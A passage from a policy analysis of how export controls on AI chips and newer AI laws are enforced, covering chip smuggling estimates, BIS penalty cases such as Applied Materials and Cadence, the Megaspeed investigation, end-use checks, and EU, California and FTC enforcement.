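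In customs statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Differences in how countries record trade may explain part of the gap. Smuggling could also explain it, because selling chips that the United States controls is legal in China, so smugglers have little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs. C4ADS (2026), a research group, traced only 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, but says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

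The controls may still have slowed China down. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese developer with a fixed budget gets fewer of them. The controls can raise prices this way even when officials don't catch the smugglers.

Violating the controls can also be profitable despite the risk of a fine. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $374,000 if that is higher. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is at most half the value of the sale, which would just cancel the profit of someone who sells chips for twice what he paid. With a 10 percent chance, it is at most a fifth, and fear of prison would have to provide the remaining deterrence. Peters asked Congress to consider higher penalties, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that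 pending legislation could raise them.

### Sales to listed companies

The largest penalties have come from end-user rules, mainly the Entity List.

| Company | Conduct | Penalty from BIS | Evidence about knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | Sold Huawei more than 7 million hard drives | $300 million | None needed; Seagate had misread the rule |
| Cadence (2025) | Sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university through a front | $95 million, plus criminal penalties | Emails showing that staff knew who the customer was |
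| Applied Materials (2026) | Sent chipmaking machines to SMIC through South Korea | $252 million | None needed; the company had misread the rule |
| Exyte | Failed to prevent transfers within China to listed companies | $1.5 million | None needed; the company reported itself |
| Bosch (2026) | Sold Huawei sensors and software | $36 million | No trial; the company cooperated |

BIS did not have to prove bad faith in most of these cases, because civil liability under export law is strict. Applied Materials is the clearest example. The company was already planning to finish some machines in South Korea instead of Massachusetts when BIS sent it an is-informed letter about SMIC in September 2020. The next day, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on the plan. The company believed that doing enough work in South Korea would make the machines foreign products, outside the EAR. It was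 also applying for licences to ship directly from Massachusetts, but feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors before BIS decided.

BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) accepts that the violations resulted from a misunderstanding. The company had relied on a customs-law test, "substantial transformation", that the EAR do not contain. BIS found 56 violations involving about $126 million of equipment and imposed the maximum fine, twice that value. It also ordered two audits and a three-year export ban, which is suspended as long as the company pays the fine and completes the audits. According to BIS (2026), the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work at the company.

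Nobody disputed that SMIC was the customer, since its name was on the orders, the bills and the shipping containers. The difficult question was whether a machine that workers began in Massachusetts and finished in South Korea was still American. Similarly, whether Seagate could sell its foreign-made drives to Huawei depended on the American technology used to make them. Seagate looked only at the last stage of manufacturing, while BIS said the whole process counted. Seagate's two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei.

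Cadence agreed to plead guilty to criminal conspiracy, which, unlike a strict-liability offense, requires proof of intent. After the United States put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in 2015, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to it, using another name for the university. According to the Justice Department, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. The instruction was in the company's email and is hard to explain innocently.

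Large companies leave this kind of evidence and often hand it over. Exyte faced a maximum penalty of $5.7 million and paid about a quarter of it after disclosing its violations, although Arnold & Porter (2026) points out that BIS still brought charges. The goods were not on the control list. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy that rewards cooperation. But a violation that is easy to prove can still take a long time to stop. Bosch's shipments had continued for four years, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026).

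Cases based on a forbidden use, without a listed customer, are much rarer. Prosecutors sometimes avoid having to prove the use by charging a lie about it. In 2008 the American company MTS Systems pleaded guilty to falsely certifying that earthquake-testing equipment for India was for non-nuclear purposes only. An is-informed letter also removes the need to prove the use. One charge against Applied Materials concerned a machine it tried to send to SMIC after the letter but before SMIC was on the Entity List, so the letter alone created the licence requirement.

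### Megaspeed and rented chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that, according to news reports cited by C4ADS, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. When the two departments described it publicly on 17 November 2026, it was still open and they announced no charges.

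Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into whether Megaspeed and other companies had made false declarations when buying servers. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that a year later, police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. But they found that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role, so they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore. Megaspeed says that it takes export rules extremely seriously and has hired an American law firm to count all its chips.

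The count matters because one suspicion is that chips went to China. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. If they are in China, prosecutors can use the ordinary rules on chips.

*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the other suspicion, that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to its chips. Even if this were proved, it might not be a crime, because the remote-access rule dates only from November 2026. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence, so officials will have to wait for a real test of the rule. The first case will probably depend on what the exporter or the data centre knew about its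 customers.

### Inspections abroad

BIS can send someone to check how a buyer uses an item. A House bill reproduced by congress.wiki states that BIS export control officers made more than 1,400 such checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. BIS had only 11 of these officers abroad as of 2025. That is roughly 130 checks per officer a year, or one every two working days, often spread over several countries.

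In a June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department's inspector general, OIG (2026), reported that officers conducted post-shipment checks on less than 1 percent of the items exported there each year. A low rate is not necessarily a problem if BIS checks the right shipments, and what happens after a failed check may matter more. A May audit by OIG (2026) found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks. BIS also did not always open an investigation after a failed check or complete enforcement action when officers could not verify a buyer.

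Failed checks may be common. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that just under a third of the State Department's end-use cases for arms exports were unfavourable in fiscal 2025. The department concentrates on suspicious transactions, so that rate can't be applied to all arms exports. But if BIS's own checks failed at a similar rate, it would need many more investigators. According to Torres Trade Law, Kessler says investigators already have more leads than they can handle. Hiring more inspectors would then lengthen the backlog unless BIS also hired more investigators.

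### Challenges in court

Few courts have ruled on whether these rules are lawful. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but those cases are harder to win. The Chinese textile company Changji Esquel brought such a case after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. In 2022 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing while the case continued.

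Criminal convictions have sometimes survived appeal, as Roth's did. Most large companies settle instead, so no judge decides whether BIS interpreted its rules correctly. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay, although its argument about South Korean assembly was worth hearing. About 90 percent of its revenue came from outside the United States, and an export ban would have threatened much of that. A company in that position may settle even if it thinks it would win. The settlement is good evidence of BIS's bargaining power but weaker evidence that its interpretation would hold up in court.

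Legion's lawsuit over the June 2026 order also ended without a ruling, so no court has decided whether the government's boldest use of export law against an AI model is legal.

### AI laws and AI products

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

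Four months is too short to judge the Commission's powers. Applied Materials tried to send its last unlicensed machine to SMIC in July 2022 and settled in February 2026, more than three and a half years later. At that pace, a case about a model released on the day the Commission's powers began would end in early 2030. AI developers may settle faster, since only a few companies are involved and the AI Office can request records from them directly. But a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which would add years.

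California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Unlike the maximum BIS fine, that amount does not rise with the value of the business at stake, so it may not deter a company with billions in revenue. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published safety plan required. OpenAI denied this and said the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

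The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a plan that OpenAI had written itself. Neither had to argue about training compute, which determines whether SB 53 covers a model. The law makes such plans enforceable, which is useful, but it also gives companies an incentive to write vague ones.

Privacy and consumer authorities have a longer enforcement record, mostly under laws older than today's AI models. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In one five-day period the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 stores across the country. Nobody could have been in all those places, so the FTC did not need to examine how the model worked.

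An FTC case against a tool held up less well. In 2024 the FTC ordered Rytr to stop offering an AI service that wrote customer reviews, because people could use it to deceive shoppers. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC withdrew the order and said the complaint had not established a violation. Unlike Rite Aid, which had harmed its own customers, Rytr offered a service that could deceive shoppers only if a user published a false review.

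European authorities have had mixed results too. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over its use of personal data and its lack of age checks, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Regulators can take the first step much faster when the evidence is public. In January 2026 California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexual images of people without their consent, two days after announcing an investigation. Users had posted many of the images on X, where investigators could see them.

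### Which facts are hard to prove

| Trigger | Evidence needed | Typical defendant | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed chip | The chip's specifications and its real destination | Trading firms, brokers and company insiders | Criminal charges, seizures and some guilty pleas |
| Listed customer | The customer's identity and whether the EAR cover the item | Large manufacturers | Large fines, audits and few trials |
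| Forbidden use | The use, and usually what the seller knew | Sellers who hid the purpose | Few cases, some of them for false statements |
| Large-scale remote access | The customer's headquarters, the computing power supplied and what the exporter or operator knew | Data centres and their suppliers | Rule too new to judge |
| Release of technology to a foreigner | What someone disclosed, to whom, and whether it was controlled | Employers and researchers | Small fines and very few trials |
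| AI model above a threshold | Training records and the developer's safety documents | Frontier developers | Laws too new to judge |
| AI product in use | Logs, outputs and what the company told users | Companies running the product | Orders and fines, some later withdrawn or annulled |

The chip cases partly support the common assumption that item rules are the easiest to enforce and end-use rules the hardest. An expert can identify an H100 in minutes but cannot tell from the chip what its owner plans to do with it. The shortage of cases about forbidden uses is only weak evidence for the assumption, because officials may prefer to charge something simpler.

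The assumption fails in cases like Applied Materials and Seagate, where the customer was obvious and the dispute was over whether the item was controlled. In the Supermicro case, the chips were plainly controlled, and the defendants allegedly disguised who would receive them. Ease of proof seems to depend less on the type of rule than on whether the defendant controls the evidence and is willing to fake it. A manufacturer with 34,000 employees keeps honest shipping records even when it has misread the law, while a smuggler replaces the labels.

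Model rules have an advantage in enforcement because the companies they cover are much more like Applied Materials than like a smuggler. A frontier developer has training logs, investors and hundreds of employees who could talk to a regulator. The man who broke into the clinic has no compliance department, so that advantage doesn't apply to him.

A legislature can also give enforcers something easier to prove, as the certificate did in the MTS case. SB 53 does this by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If a company told the public that a model could not help with an attack on the power grid, but its own tests had found that it could, the attorney general could compare the statement with the test results, without waiting for an attack or proving how anyone intended to use the model.
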